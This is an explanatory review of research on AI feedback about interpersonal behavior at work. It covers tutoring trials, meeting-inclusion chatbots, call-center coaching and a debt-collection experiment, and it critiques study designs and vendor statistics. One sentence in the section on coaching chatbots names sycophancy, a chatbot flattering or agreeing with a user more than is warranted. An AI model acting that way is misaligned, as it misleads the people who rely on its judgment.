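# Does AI Feedback on Interpersonal Behavior Change How People Act at Work?

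## What counts as AI feedback on interpersonal behavior, and how is its effect measured?

AI feedback on interpersonal behavior is a machine-generated score, comment or suggestion about how a person behaved toward others, delivered to that person directly or through someone else. For example, a call-center agent may see an empathy gauge turn red during a call, or a manager may get a report after a meeting showing that she talked for 60% of it. Employers buy these tools hoping that staff will treat customers, colleagues and subordinates better. Researchers have mostly tested whether this happens where organizations already record conversations, such as in call centers, online teaching and policing, and they know less about ordinary meetings and leadership.

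A product labeled "coaching" may not give feedback. Verint's *Coaching Bot* analyzes a customer call as it happens and shows the agent a suggested next action, an answer to an objection or a compliance reminder. This is AI assistance rather than feedback, because the bot supplies wording or actions during the task instead of commenting on what the agent did. An agent who reads the suggested lines aloud may well sound more helpful, but may sound the same as before as soon as the bot is gone.

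Monitoring for discipline is harder to separate from feedback, because the same software can do both. The call-center tool in NICE's *Real-Time Interaction Guidance* scores agents on behaviors such as empathy, interruption and speed of speech. Agents see their scores during the call, and supervisors can see them too. NICE says this helps supervisors spot agents who need help. But a supervisor could also collect low scores for a warning letter, which would be monitoring for discipline, and that possibility affects how staff receive the feedback.

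Some products do two of these things at once. The NICE tool can also assist agents by reminding them if they have not said a required sentence within the first 30 seconds. Microsoft's *Get email coaching with Copilot in Outlook* describes software that comments on a draft's tone and clarity and on how the reader may feel about it, but also has an "Apply all suggestions" button that rewrites the email. Researchers who look only at the sent emails cannot tell whether a writer used the feedback to revise the draft or pressed the button, which is assistance.

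Another borderline case is a chatbot that Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built and describe in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*. After a meeting, it asks people what bothered them and, with their approval, passes the complaint on anonymously before the next meeting. People make most of the judgments, but the chatbot adds its own suggestion based on data from the previous meeting, so the system partly fits the definition.

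### From a recording to a message

Tools that give feedback on speech follow roughly the same steps. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, and the software works out who said what, a step engineers call diarization. This is easier in video meetings, where the software can often use each participant's own audio channel, than with one microphone on a table. A program may then measure features such as pace, interruptions or share of speaking time, or a language model may write a judgment based on the transcript. The software turns the result into a score and reports it to the person, a trainer or a manager.

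*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 1,030 volunteer tutors, most of them high school students. They taught mathematics for the SAT, an American college-entrance test, to small groups over Zoom. Software transcribed each session. One model identified the tutor's questions, and a classifier trained on annotated classroom talk marked those that pressed learners for an answer or a reason, which the researchers call eliciting. Another model measured uptake, or how much the tutor built on what learners had said. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, read the transcript and wrote one to three suggestions.

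The message usually reached the platform within a few hours and appeared before the tutor's next session. The full version compared the tutor's share of the talk with the average for the same session, showed up to three moments from the transcript, gave the suggestions and prompted the tutor to write a short reflection. Tutors who had not opened it one day before their next session got an email reminder.

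Written messages take fewer steps to analyze, since a chat log already records who wrote what. In *Teaming in the AI Era* (2025), a system called tAIfa computes seven measures from a team's messages. One, language style matching, measures how similarly teammates use function words such as "the" and "of". A language model turns the measures into advice, and the system sends each member a private message and the whole team a public one.

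A mistake at any step can affect the message. For example, crediting a sentence to the wrong speaker changes two people's figures. Employers' choices also affect the message. NICE's *Real-Time Interaction Guidance for Supervisors* describes scores from 1 to 100 with green, yellow and red bands, and each customer decides where the bands begin, so a red gauge reflects the employer's threshold as well as the agent's conduct.

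### The main forms

Some AI feedback appears during the conversation. Dialpad's *Real-Time Assist Speech Coaching* (2025) describes on-screen reminders for people on calls who talk too quickly or dominate the conversation. Other feedback comes in a report afterward. Read AI's *How does Read's coaching work?* describes results for clarity, inclusion and impact. Only the user can see these results, even if colleagues have access to the rest of the meeting report. AI can also comment on a draft, as Copilot in Outlook currently does.

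Coaching chatbots work through dialogue. Valence's *Nadia overview* describes Nadia as a leadership coach for staff at every level, with unprompted check-ins and reminders, and Valence's *Meet Nadia, your AI coach* adds that it uses what it has learned about the user's work. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted, is a particular worry when such a chatbot has only the user's account of a quarrel.

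Rehearsal is a variant of the chatbot form. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a system in which managers practice a difficult talk aloud with a simulated employee, and the language model Claude then lists strengths and suggests rephrasings. The feedback can help a real employee only if there is transfer, meaning that the change carries over to situations without feedback. Every form also raises the related question of persistence, or how much of the change remains after the feedback stops.

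Researchers disagree about whether feedback should come during or after an interaction. *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-Verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (2026) argues for live display because people can notice and adjust their behavior during the meeting. Demszky and colleagues chose feedback after the session because it costs less to produce and may distract less. Commercial products don't settle the question either. Microsoft (2025) withdrew Speaker Coach from Teams after a preview, and NICE no longer offers its live guidance to new customers.

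### Which outcomes deserve most weight

Self-report is the weakest outcome measure. Demszky and colleagues interviewed 17 tutors who had received feedback. Fourteen recalled acting on the summary statistics, and the tutors consistently described trying to talk less and draw learners in. But recordings from the whole trial show no change in tutors' share of speaking time, which averaged 91.5% in the group without feedback. The tutors were probably sincere, but they were reporting effort, and one said it was hard to increase participation even though it was easy to try.

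Machine-scored outcomes come next: results that an algorithm measures, sometimes the same one that gave the feedback. They are cheap enough to cover thousands of conversations, and some are simple to interpret. Speaking-time balance, for example, is how evenly people share the talking in a meeting, and researchers often express it as a Gini coefficient:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of speakers) / (2n² × mean share)

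Here n is the number of people and each x is one person's share of the talk. Equal shares give 0. In a group of four, shares of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% give 0.40, and one person doing all the talking gives 0.75.

Scores for empathy or good questioning are less reliable, especially when the tool that gives the feedback is also used to measure its effect. Suppose a model counts frequent apologies as empathy. It will advise agents to apologize more and then score them higher for doing so, even though customers notice no improvement. An error that affected everyone equally would barely distort a comparison between groups, but this one inflates the treated group's scores, because the feedback pushes that group toward the behavior the model overrates.

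People also pick up the tool's preferred phrases. In the tutor trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to recommend "what questions do you have?" over "any questions?", and three tutors independently described making that switch. Their accounts are evidence that they took in the advice, but counting a tutor's questions cannot show whether the new wording helps learners.

Demszky and colleagues reduced the problem by including two outcomes that they never showed to tutors or learners. A separate classifier found that learners expressed reasoning 0.24 more times an hour than the control group, an increase of 15%. Learners also asked 0.43 more questions an hour, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Both measures are still machine-scored, but they are based on what learners said, so a tutor could not raise them just by repeating a recommended phrase.

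Ratings by people who do not know who received feedback are better evidence of changed behavior. These raters also make mistakes, but they cannot knowingly favor the treated group. They can also judge whether a question was good, whereas a classifier mostly detects that someone asked one. Studies often use algorithms instead, partly because human raters are expensive.

Results for the other party, such as whether the customer's problem is solved, the learner learns or the employee stays, rank highest because they are usually the reason for giving the feedback. In the tutor trial, the feedback produced no detectable change over four weeks in learners' attendance, practice-test results or ratings of the sessions. This null result needs some caution, because many things besides a tutor's questions affect test scores, and the practice tests came in different forms that were not directly comparable.

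### The offer effect

A tool can help everyone who uses it and still do little for an organization if few people use it. Suppose an employer gives 1,000 people a dashboard showing how often they interrupt others. The 300 who open it do 10% better than they would have without it, and the other 700 don't change. The average gain across all 1,000 is 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 0% = 3%. The 30% is the use rate, the share of people offered the tool who look at the feedback. The 3% is the offer effect, the average effect on everyone offered the tool, whether or not they use it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect.

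An employer deciding whether to buy the dashboard for the whole staff needs the 3% figure. Low use also makes the effect harder to detect. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a trial needs about eleven times as many people to detect 3% as to detect 10%, other things equal.

Comparing the 300 users with the 700 non-users would be misleading, because people who choose to look at data on their own interruptions are probably more eager to improve than those who don't. If the dashboard were worthless, but the same 300 people also signed up for a communication course and improved by 10% because of it, this comparison would attribute the full 10% to the dashboard. Comparing people randomly offered the dashboard with people not offered it would correctly show no effect. For this reason, Demszky and colleagues compared tutors by assigned group, whether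 or not the tutors had viewed their feedback.

Dividing the offer effect by the use rate gives the effect on users, if the offer doesn't change the behavior of people who ignore it. A similar correction in the tutor trial accounted for messages that never arrived. Because of an error in the second of the trial's two rounds, only 20 of the 342 tutors who should have received feedback on the opening session got it. The correction raised the estimated gain in eliciting from 8% to 9.6%, assuming that an email announcing the feedback had not itself changed anyone's behavior.

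Figures published by the companies that make these tools rarely allow this kind of analysis. Verint reports that a mortgage lender's net promoter score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend a firm, rose from +3 to +39 with live coaching, but it gives no comparison group. Verint also advises the companies that use its tool to pick out the agents who need assistance. People chosen when they are doing badly tend to return toward their usual level anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would make almost any tool look more effective than it is.

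### Believing that an AI is helping

Random assignment does not remove the AI placebo effect, in which believing that an AI is helping changes people's ratings or behavior, regardless of what the AI does. Kosch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an adaptive AI would support them in a task. Participants expected to do better and afterward believed they had, although their measured performance had not changed.

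Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, had 64 participants identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second, once with a supposed AI switched on and once with it off. No AI existed in either condition. Even those told that the system was harmful and unreliable expected it to help, and participants did slightly better with it "on". In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), by contrast, an AI label on a computer mouse raised people's expectations but had no other effect.

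None of these experiments involved behavior toward other people, but they suggest that favorable ratings of an AI coach are weak evidence of its effect. They also suggest that a trial comparing AI feedback with no feedback measures the combined effect of the feedback's content and people's belief in it. Giving the comparison group a plausible but empty message would help separate the two. Researchers can also give everyone the same feedback and tell only some people that it comes from an AI. The resulting difference in performance is the disclosure effect. Belief in the AI also creates a risk of over-reliance, which means following its judgment when it is wrong or when one's own is better.

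### What research on human feedback predicts

Long before AI, feedback helped performance in some cases and hurt it in others. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate gain, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Chance variation between samples could not explain the harmful cases. Kluger and DeNisi noted in a later summary that praise and criticism had similar effects on average, so the difference between them could not explain those cases either.

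Their proposed explanation is that feedback tends to work less well as it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. If that is right, a comment on someone's empathy is riskier than a comment on their typing speed, though the meta-analysis covered task performance in general and did not test this for AI feedback.

The tutor trial's gains of about 0.12 standard deviations are less than a third of that historical average. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the tutor estimate measures the effect of being offered feedback, and many messages failed to arrive. The finding that a third of feedback effects were harmful matters more for interpreting the trials of AI feedback, because an average effect near zero can mean either that nobody changed or that some people improved while others got worse.

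## Does feedback on meetings change how people take part?

Feedback on meetings makes people more aware of how they behave in them, and many say they then try to behave differently. The evidence that they succeed is weak. Most of the studies were small, several had no comparison group, and the one large randomized trial in a workplace did not test feedback on conduct.

Many of these tools aim to spread the talking more evenly, so researchers often measure the balance of speaking time. The Gini coefficient is one such measure. Suppose four people speak for 12, 7, 4 and 2 minutes in a 25-minute meeting. The differences between the six pairs of speakers add up to 33 minutes, or 66 when each pair is counted in both directions, as the formula requires. The mean speaking time is 6.25 minutes, so the coefficient is 66 / (2 × 4² × 6.25) = 66/200 = 0.33. If the most talkative person speaks for four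 minutes less the following week and the two quietest each speak for two minutes more, the times become 8, 7, 6 and 4 minutes. The differences then add up to 13 minutes, and the coefficient falls to 26/200 = 0.13.

### Showing people their own figures

The early tools let people decide how to use the feedback. In *CoCo* (Samrose, Zhao and colleagues, 2017), 39 people in ten groups held two video discussions, one about surviving a shipwreck and one about surviving on the moon. Between the discussions, a chat assistant showed each person graphs of participation, turn-taking, emotional tone and shared smiles. It gave no instructions, but it told anyone who asked for more detail that equal participation is healthy for a group.

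Six of the eight groups with usable audio shared the talking more evenly in their second discussion. In one group, the shares went from 55%, 26%, 12% and 7% to 31%, 31%, 11% and 27%, which lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.16. Nearly all of that change came from two people. The one who had dominated the first discussion talked less, and the one who had been silent for half of it talked more.

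Samrose and colleagues reported the overall shift as statistically significant (t(7) = 2.02, p < 0.05). With eight groups, that result is significant at the 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which detects change in just the expected direction. A two-tailed test gives a p of about 0.08. Every group got feedback, so the talking may have evened out because people had got used to one another and to the software. People also smiled and showed joy less often in the second discussion, perhaps because they were concentrating harder or had grown self-conscious.

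Samrose and other colleagues later built MeetingCoach (2021), a dashboard that people consult after a meeting. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2026) report in *Nudging Attention to Workplace Meeting Goals* that it improved awareness of meeting dynamics among 23 participants, which is not the same as changing their behavior. Some users also distrusted AI's reading of emotions. One user quoted in *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) didn't feel that AI was "good enough at sentiment".

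### Why equal talk is an imperfect proxy for inclusion

Less equal speaking time does not necessarily mean a worse meeting. In one CoCo group, speaking shares became less equal after feedback, going from 35%, 27%, 20% and 18% to 29%, 41%, 19% and 11%, which raised the Gini coefficient from about 0.15 to 0.25. The man whose share rose to 41% had worked out how to distill seawater with a water container, a rum bottle and a waterproof sheet. The others were impressed and put all three items on the group's final list of five.

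In their later study of the chatbot Emily, Houtti and colleagues define inclusion as everyone being able to take part in the manner and amount they choose, without others impeding them. Speaking time doesn't show whether people spoke as much as they chose to. Someone with 5% of the talk may have had nothing to add, or may have been cut off all six times they tried to speak, and the coefficient would be the same. It would also be the same if the people who talked most and least swapped places. Some people have good reason to talk more than others, such as the person running the meeting or the only one who knows the client.

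An uneven split is therefore better treated as a reason to ask people how the meeting is going for them than as proof that something is wrong. Houtti and colleagues built a tool based on this idea.

### Private criticism is easy to explain away

*Observe, Ask, Intervene* studied 68 students in 12 groups who did the shipwreck task online. Seven of the groups had a "virtual co-host", a simple rule-based program that tracked speaking time. Partway through, it privately asked the quieter members whether they had felt able to express themselves, whether anyone's behavior had held them back, and whether they wanted to pass anything on to the host. If their answers indicated a problem, the host received a private bar chart of the other members' speaking times, with advice on drawing people in. If a member said someone's behavior had held them back, the most talkative person also got a private chart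 and a suggestion to let others contribute. The charts updated every four minutes.

The people who received this criticism mostly explained it away. One host did 68.7% of the talking and finished the task in about 13 minutes, compared with 28 for the median group. In an interview, the host said they had asked for opinions before every decision, and that a quiet member with something to say would have said it. A talkative participant who read the messages felt they were treating everyone fairly, while another member of the same meeting was frustrated that the discussion moved too fast. The other two talkative participants interviewed had missed every message.

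One host insisted that the meeting was already inclusive, though one group member had spoken for ten seconds in more than eight minutes. The host may have been right. That member later told the researchers that the meeting had gone well and "I did not need to add my voice."

These accounts come from very few people, some of whom had reason to doubt the feedback. In the first five groups with the co-host, members' answers triggered the charts and advice only twice, once because of an input error. The researchers then triggered them by hand in two more groups, regardless of what the quieter members had answered, so some hosts were dismissing complaints that nobody had made.

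Even so, people in the groups with the co-host rated their meetings better on two of the four scales analyzed, communication (p = 0.005) and the influence of status (p = 0.04). The results were similar when the researchers left out the groups that had received charts and advice. Houtti and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to an AI placebo effect, and think the questions may have contributed too. Differences between the groups could also have affected the ratings, because the researchers assigned some groups to the co-host by hand to keep the numbers balanced. An employer who looked only at these ratings would have concluded that the tool worked.

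Houtti and colleagues think the criticism failed because a program exerts little social pressure. They contrast their result with an earlier experiment by DiMicco and colleagues, in which a chart on a screen the whole group could see led people who talked too much to cut back. On this view, people respond more to the thought that colleagues can see how much they talk than to the information itself. This explanation is plausible, but Houtti and colleagues did not test a public version of their charts, so the difference in results could have other causes.

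People tend to prefer private messages, which is a problem for designers if public feedback works better. Even quiet members who stood to gain from a public chart told researchers that it would put people on the spot. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), which tested AI reminders about a meeting's goals, some participants liked reminders that the whole team could see. Others wanted private reminders so that they could think about them without being judged, particularly in hierarchical meetings.

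### Emily: asking people to set a goal and recall a failure

Emily, the 2026 study's chatbot for passing on complaints anonymously, keeps the message private but is designed to make it harder to dismiss. After a meeting, it talks with each person separately, drawing on attendance and speaking times, and drafts feedback for one colleague or for everyone. Before the next meeting, it gives each recipient the feedback and starts a short conversation based on the induced hypocrisy procedure, a technique from social psychology.

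The procedure has two steps. First, the person endorses a norm in their own words by setting a goal based on the feedback, such as leaving room for others to speak. Emily may propose goals but not impose them. Second, the person recalls a time they failed to meet that goal. The gap between what they endorsed and what they remember doing is uncomfortable, and in theory people reduce the discomfort by acting on the norm. A host can dispute a chatbot's chart but will find it harder to dispute a goal and a memory they supplied themselves. The goal and the recalled failure then stay on that person's screen throughout the meeting.

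Houtti and colleagues first tested Emily in a lab with 28 people in seven groups of three to five. Members of each group knew one another well. Each group held two 25-minute meetings, one for the shipwreck task and one for a murder mystery they had to solve, and the researchers varied which task came first. The first meeting was the control. Before it, participants only read a note from Emily saying it would ask for feedback afterward. After the meeting, they gave feedback, took a break of about ten minutes, had the goal-setting conversation and held the second meeting.

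On a scale from 0 to 1, people's median rating of Emily's influence on how they took part rose from 0.13 in the control meeting to 0.75 in the second meeting (p < 0.001). Ratings also improved on four of five measures of meeting quality: discussion quality, efficiency, teamwork and the influence of status. The fifth, communication, had little room to improve because its median was already at the maximum. Attraction to the group did not change significantly.

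The increase in reported influence is less impressive than it looks. Emily had only announced that it would be back later before the control meeting, so people had almost no influence to report. Before the second meeting, they had just told Emily what they intended to do differently.

Speaking time is a better test, but the results are uncertain. Neither of the two statistical tests was significant, although according to the paper's abstract the agent "made speaking times more balanced". One test compared each group's Gini coefficients across its two meetings (p = 0.11). The other used each person's distance from an equal share of speaking time, on a logarithmic scale. The average distance shrank by 0.146 (p = 0.15), which, assuming natural logarithms, is about the same as going from 1.5 times an equal share to 1.3 times.

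Houtti and colleagues argue that the two tests, together with what participants said, point to a small or moderate effect that a larger study could confirm, but the data are compatible with either a useful effect or no effect. With only seven groups, nearly all of them have to change in the same direction for the first test to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. But the two tests are not independent evidence, since both use the same recordings. The test on Gini coefficients was also one-tailed, and a two-tailed version would give a p-value of about 0.22.

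Another problem is that the control meeting always came first, so anything that makes a second meeting go better would look like an effect of Emily. Groups may have learned how to divide up the work, or relaxed once they knew the platform. The researchers reduced this risk by recruiting people who already knew one another and by using two very different tasks. They could not have reversed the order, because Emily has to collect feedback on an earlier meeting. But they could have had other groups hold two meetings without the goal-setting conversation, to measure how much people improve anyway.

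### Trying it at a consulting firm

The researchers then tested Emily at a consulting firm with about 60 employees in New York and Delhi. They spent the first of three weeks fixing technical problems, used the second as the control and included the goal-setting conversation in the third. Ten people attended their meetings in both of the last two weeks, and nine of them gave interviews. Most of the meetings had only two people.

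Reported influence rose only from 0.50 to 0.63 (p = 0.06), and no measure of meeting quality changed detectably. Ten people are too few to rule out an improvement, but the interviews suggest why the effect might be smaller than in the lab.

People were short of time because the firm bills by the hour and meetings run back to back, and several hurried through the conversation to get to work. Many also found Emily's questions about inclusion out of place in a quick chat about the day's tasks. Senior staff saw less use for the tool than junior staff, who find it harder to criticize their superiors. Several people wanted to give criticism in person, where they could explain it and see how the other person took it.

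As a result, only four of the ten at the firm gave any feedback, compared with 20 of 28 in the lab. Three of the four offered only praise, although Emily was built to carry criticism between colleagues.

Some people benefited anyway. One participant typed that their goal was to get things done, and Emily steered them toward balancing participation. They accepted the goal and said seeing it on the screen made them more mindful of it. When a more senior participant tried to rush, Emily told them to dig deeper. The participant realized that for months they had been giving a less experienced consultant explanations that assumed too much knowledge, and resolved to go back to basics. Measuring speaking time would not detect that change, though it may have mattered more to the consultant than a few extra minutes of talk. The researchers did not check whether it lasted.

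Both cases are better evidence for guided reflection than for AI feedback. The benefit came from being made to stop and think, and neither person described acting on a colleague's criticism or an AI's assessment of their behavior.

Live feedback takes less time, because it needs no separate conversation. In *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-Verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings*, 18 knowledge workers used a sidebar called Novecs that showed them when they were smiling, nodding, looking at the screen or slouching. They used it in at least five of their own meetings without feedback, then in at least ten with it. In interviews afterward, participants said the display made them more aware of these cues in the moment. But everyone got the feedback, and people can report greater awareness without behaving differently.

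### The largest workplace trial tested goals, not conduct

Tankelevitch and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran a much larger experiment with 361 Microsoft employees, covering 7,196 meetings over two weeks. Five minutes before a meeting, a bot in Microsoft Teams asked the 163 people in the treatment group to choose what success would look like from a fixed list of goals, such as "Decision is made". After the meeting, it asked them and the 198 people in the control group how effective the meeting had been.

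No AI judged anyone's behavior, so the trial provides no direct evidence about AI feedback. It is still useful because it shows what happens when software asks busy people to reflect on ordinary meetings, and it has the random assignment and sample size that the other studies lack.

Being offered the prompts had no detectable effect on how effective people rated their meetings (p = 0.36). There was also no detectable effect in the meetings where people answered the prompts as intended (p = 0.6). At the end of the two weeks, 57% of the treatment group and 52% of the control group said that taking part in the study had made their meetings more effective, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The figures for engagement were 43% and 34%, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.05).

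Late answers may be part of the explanation. Among people who completed the pre-meeting survey, the median response came 26 minutes after the bot sent it, or about 21 minutes after the meeting's scheduled start. The median meeting was scheduled to last 30 minutes, so many people didn't answer until the meeting was mostly over. One participant said that even five minutes beforehand was too late to change anything, because they prepared hours in advance.

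People may also have lacked the power to act on their reflections. They had organized only 28% of the meetings, and those who were only attending found the prompts less helpful. One participant had told the organizer of a daily meeting that it was a waste of time, and the organizer had disagreed. Feedback on people's own conduct would partly avoid this problem, since anyone can interrupt less without permission. But a junior employee who learns that they speak too little may still need someone else to make room for them.

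Both groups reported that they were clearer about their meetings' goals and communicated them more often than before the study. Tankelevitch and colleagues think that the survey after each meeting, which they had intended only as a measurement, prompted the control group to reflect as well. In written comments, 60% of the control group and 57% of the treatment group described becoming more aware or acting differently. Some in the control group began to notice when people dominated a conversation or strayed from its purpose. This explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because every group received surveys. People who volunteer for a study of meetings may become more attentive to them even without surveys.

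If a questionnaire after each meeting is enough to make people reflect, a trial of AI feedback that gives one to both groups may underestimate the feedback's effect in an office where nobody fills in questionnaires. Measuring behavior automatically, such as by tracking speaking time, would reduce the problem, provided that people do not change their behavior just because software is recording them.

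### What a vendor's figures can't establish

Read AI, which sells meeting software, suggests that feedback on meetings does change how people take part. Its *Power Dynamics in Meetings* draws on 159,870 meetings that its product analyzed over 60 days. Managers spoke only about 3% more than other staff, after adjustment for the number of people in each group, and women spoke about 9% more than their share of attendance would predict. Earlier research has generally found that senior people and men dominate meetings. The company presents its figures under the heading "AI Levels the Playing Field in Meetings".

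The dataset has no meetings without AI, so it cannot show that AI made participation more equal. Read AI instead compares its data with earlier studies of other people in other settings, including faculty meetings and scientific conferences. Organizations that buy meeting analytics may already have cared about equal participation, and Read AI itself notes that correlation isn't causation. The company also inferred gender from first names, and errors in doing so could distort the 9% figure. The figures also don't show how many participants looked at their feedback, so even a real effect might come from the recording alone.

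In hybrid meetings, however, people in the conference room spoke more than five times as much as those who joined remotely. Read AI attributes this to people in the room forgetting that the AI is there. That may be true, but the company also credits AI when talk is balanced, so without a comparison group no result could count against the product.

The company could find out with its existing software. It could analyze every meeting at willing employers, show the results to a randomly chosen half of the teams for a few months, and compare the two halves' speaking times. Both halves would know that software was recording them, so any difference would come from the feedback. To learn whether people felt more included, the company would also have to ask them.

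## Does feedback on calls change how staff speak to customers?

Feedback on recorded calls makes staff faster, and in debt collection it brings in more money. There is less evidence that it improves how staff speak to customers. Only one of the four main studies reports directly on the words staff used. It found small changes in speech habits and little sign that customers noticed.

Call centers are still a better place than meetings to test AI feedback. They record every call, many people do the same job, and a computer often assigns calls at random, so agents' results don't depend on who gets the easier customers.

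### Giving the data to trainers

*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied 147 agents who handled 187,839 calls at a large European financial firm. Most callers asked about pensions, and roughly a quarter of the calls concerned a death. All but the most experienced agents met a personal trainer for 30 to 60 minutes about every two weeks. Trainers used to prepare by picking three of an agent's calls and writing a report on them. Agents and trainers both complained that these calls were often not typical, and they sometimes argued about it.

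In 2023 the company gave trainers software that analyzed every call. It labeled the topic, measured how long the agent spent talking, silent or with the customer on hold, and marked good and bad speech habits that the company had defined. Agents could not see this data, and their trainers decided what to pass on.

The company introduced the software in a staggered rollout. The trainers of two teams got the data in May and those of two more in July, while the fifth team waited until November, after the study had ended. The researchers could therefore compare teams that had started with teams that had not. Suppose calls in the May teams become 80 seconds shorter between April and June, while calls in the waiting teams become 20 seconds shorter because customers' questions are simpler in June. The estimated effect is then a reduction of 60 seconds. This method works only if all the teams would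 otherwise have changed at the same rate. Fouarge and colleagues found no clear difference in trends over the three months before the rollout.

The preferred estimate is that average handling time fell by 61 seconds from 636, or a little under 10%. That is close to the 8.5% reduction Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for AI-suggested chat replies. Agents talked for about 32 seconds less per call and put customers on hold for about 23 seconds less.

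Much of this improvement probably came from agents learning more about pensions and looking up fewer answers, rather than from better manners. Agents in their first four months saved 131 seconds per call, compared with 41 for everyone else. These newer agents saved the most time, 149 seconds, on the topics they had previously found hardest.

The changes in speech were smaller. The software recorded whether each call contained fillers such as "um", hedges such as "maybe" or "I think", and diminutives such as "sec" for "second". Among agents with at least five months' service, the share of calls with fillers fell 4.4 percentage points from 52%, and the share with hedges fell by the same amount from 42%. The share with diminutives fell 3 points from 33%, though that result is less certain. The estimates for newcomers were about as large, so they may have changed how they spoke too, but there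 were too few of them to rule out chance.

Agents who use fewer fillers and hedges do not necessarily give better service. In the company's data, customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents who used more fillers and lower ratings to agents who used more diminutives. Hedging was unrelated to ratings, and it can be honest when an agent isn't sure how a rule applies.

Customers' ratings are a better test, and they rose by 0.44 points (about 5%) from an average of 8.23. The increase is significant only at the 10% level, and customers rated only about 7% of calls. Newcomers' ratings rose by 0.46 points. Ratings of longer-serving agents, whose speech habits changed most clearly, fell by an estimated 0.30 points, which could be due to chance. These figures are hard to reconcile, since the overall gain could be 0.44 only if newcomers accounted for nearly all the weight in the average. If customers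 did notice an improvement, they probably noticed that new agents knew the answer more often.

### Why five teams are too few

The company introduced the software team by team, and each team had its own trainer. If one trainer happened to improve that summer, or a manager began pressing one team about long calls, the estimated effect of the AI would include the resulting changes. Fouarge and colleagues' margins of error account for the relationship between one agent's results from month to month, but not for events that affect a whole team at once.

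There are only 30 ways to divide five teams into two that start in May, two that start in July and one that waits. Even if the company had chosen the order at random, a test that treated each team as a single unit could not give a p-value below 1/30, or about 0.03. The published p-value is below 0.01 because the calculation treats agents as independent of one another. The company said it had no particular purpose in choosing the order, which is reassuring but not the same as choosing at random.

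The teams that got the data also had more newcomers, who get faster with practice anyway. Adjusting for length of service cut the estimate from 92 seconds to 61. But the study's dataset has a single category for everyone with up to four months' service, so the adjustment can't separate people in their first week from people in their fourth month. Some of the remaining 61 seconds could be ordinary learning. In a simpler version of the analysis, the gap between the groups grew from about 60 seconds to about 120 over the following months, which would happen if the training was useful or if the many beginners were simply improving with practice.

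Two checks make the result more believable. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers left out the most experienced agents, who were all in the fifth team and never took part in the standard training. It was also similar when they compared the May teams only with the July teams, which worked at a distant site and had not yet started. The AI data probably shortened calls, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

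### Who wrote the feedback, and who staff think wrote it

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of believing that an AI wrote it. They analyzed a month-long experiment at a large Asian lender, where call-center staff phoned people who were more than 15 days late on loans, mostly for consumer goods. The 265 employees were on probation and averaged about 20 years old. Each made 100 calls a day to a randomly assigned list of debtors.

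Each employee got a daily email with transcripts of the previous day's calls that contained mistakes. The email highlighted each mistake and recommended better wording. Mistakes included giving vague information, trying to persuade the customer in an unsuitable way, and insulting them. An AI system wrote the feedback for 133 employees, and six experienced managers wrote it for the other 132. The AI and the managers both reviewed five calls per employee per day, so any advantage for the AI could not come from covering more calls.

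The company also told about half of each group, chosen at random, that the feedback came from "the AI feedback system" and told the rest that it came from "a manager in the quality control department". This meant about half of the staff were misinformed about the source. The table shows how much the average employee in each group collected per day, in a local currency worth about a seventh of a US dollar.

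| | Staff told that an AI wrote it | Staff told that a manager wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **An AI wrote it** | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| **Managers wrote it** | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who got feedback written by the AI collected 12.9% more than those who got feedback written by managers, averaged over what the company told them about its source. Whoever actually wrote the feedback, employees who were told it came from an AI collected 5.4% less than those who were told it came from a manager, a loss called the disclosure effect.

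A lender that openly replaced its managers' feedback with the AI's would move from 10,489 to 11,212, a gain of 6.9%. If it claimed that managers were still writing the emails, it would gain 13.3%. Disclosing the AI would therefore cut the gain by about half, at least for a month. But the experiment could not show what happens when staff discover that their employer lied.

In one of the laboratory studies of the AI placebo effect, people performed slightly better when they believed an AI was involved, but that belief did harm among the debt collectors. One likely reason is that the laboratory participants thought the AI was helping them, while the debt collectors thought it was judging them.

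A survey after the experiment supports this explanation. Staff who were told that an AI assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them. Tong and colleagues treat this worry as a misperception, because the lender was using the AI to improve its staff's work. But they also cite a report that a quarter of call-center operators were considering replacing human agents with AI, so the staff had some reason to worry.

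The disclosure effect was clear among employees in their first three months and undetectable among those who had been there longer. Tong and colleagues suggest that longer-serving staff feel more secure. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months, so the experiment is weak evidence about how veterans would react. The effect may also be different now, because the experiment took place before ChatGPT existed and none of the staff had previously received AI feedback.

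The AI's feedback was probably more effective because it identified more mistakes, about 24 per email compared with 11 for the managers, and suggested more corrections for each mistake. By the fourth week, more of the mistakes flagged in the first week had disappeared from the AI's emails than from the managers'. Part of that difference is automatic, because the AI had flagged about twice as many mistakes to begin with. The amount of money collected is better evidence that the longer lists were useful.

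The amount collected is a poor measure of how staff treated debtors. Collections would rise if feedback stopped employees from insulting people, which probably makes calls better for both sides, but also if it taught them to apply more pressure. The researchers did not report debtors' views of the calls. The trial also had no group without feedback, so it compares AI feedback with managers' feedback and cannot show how much either helped.

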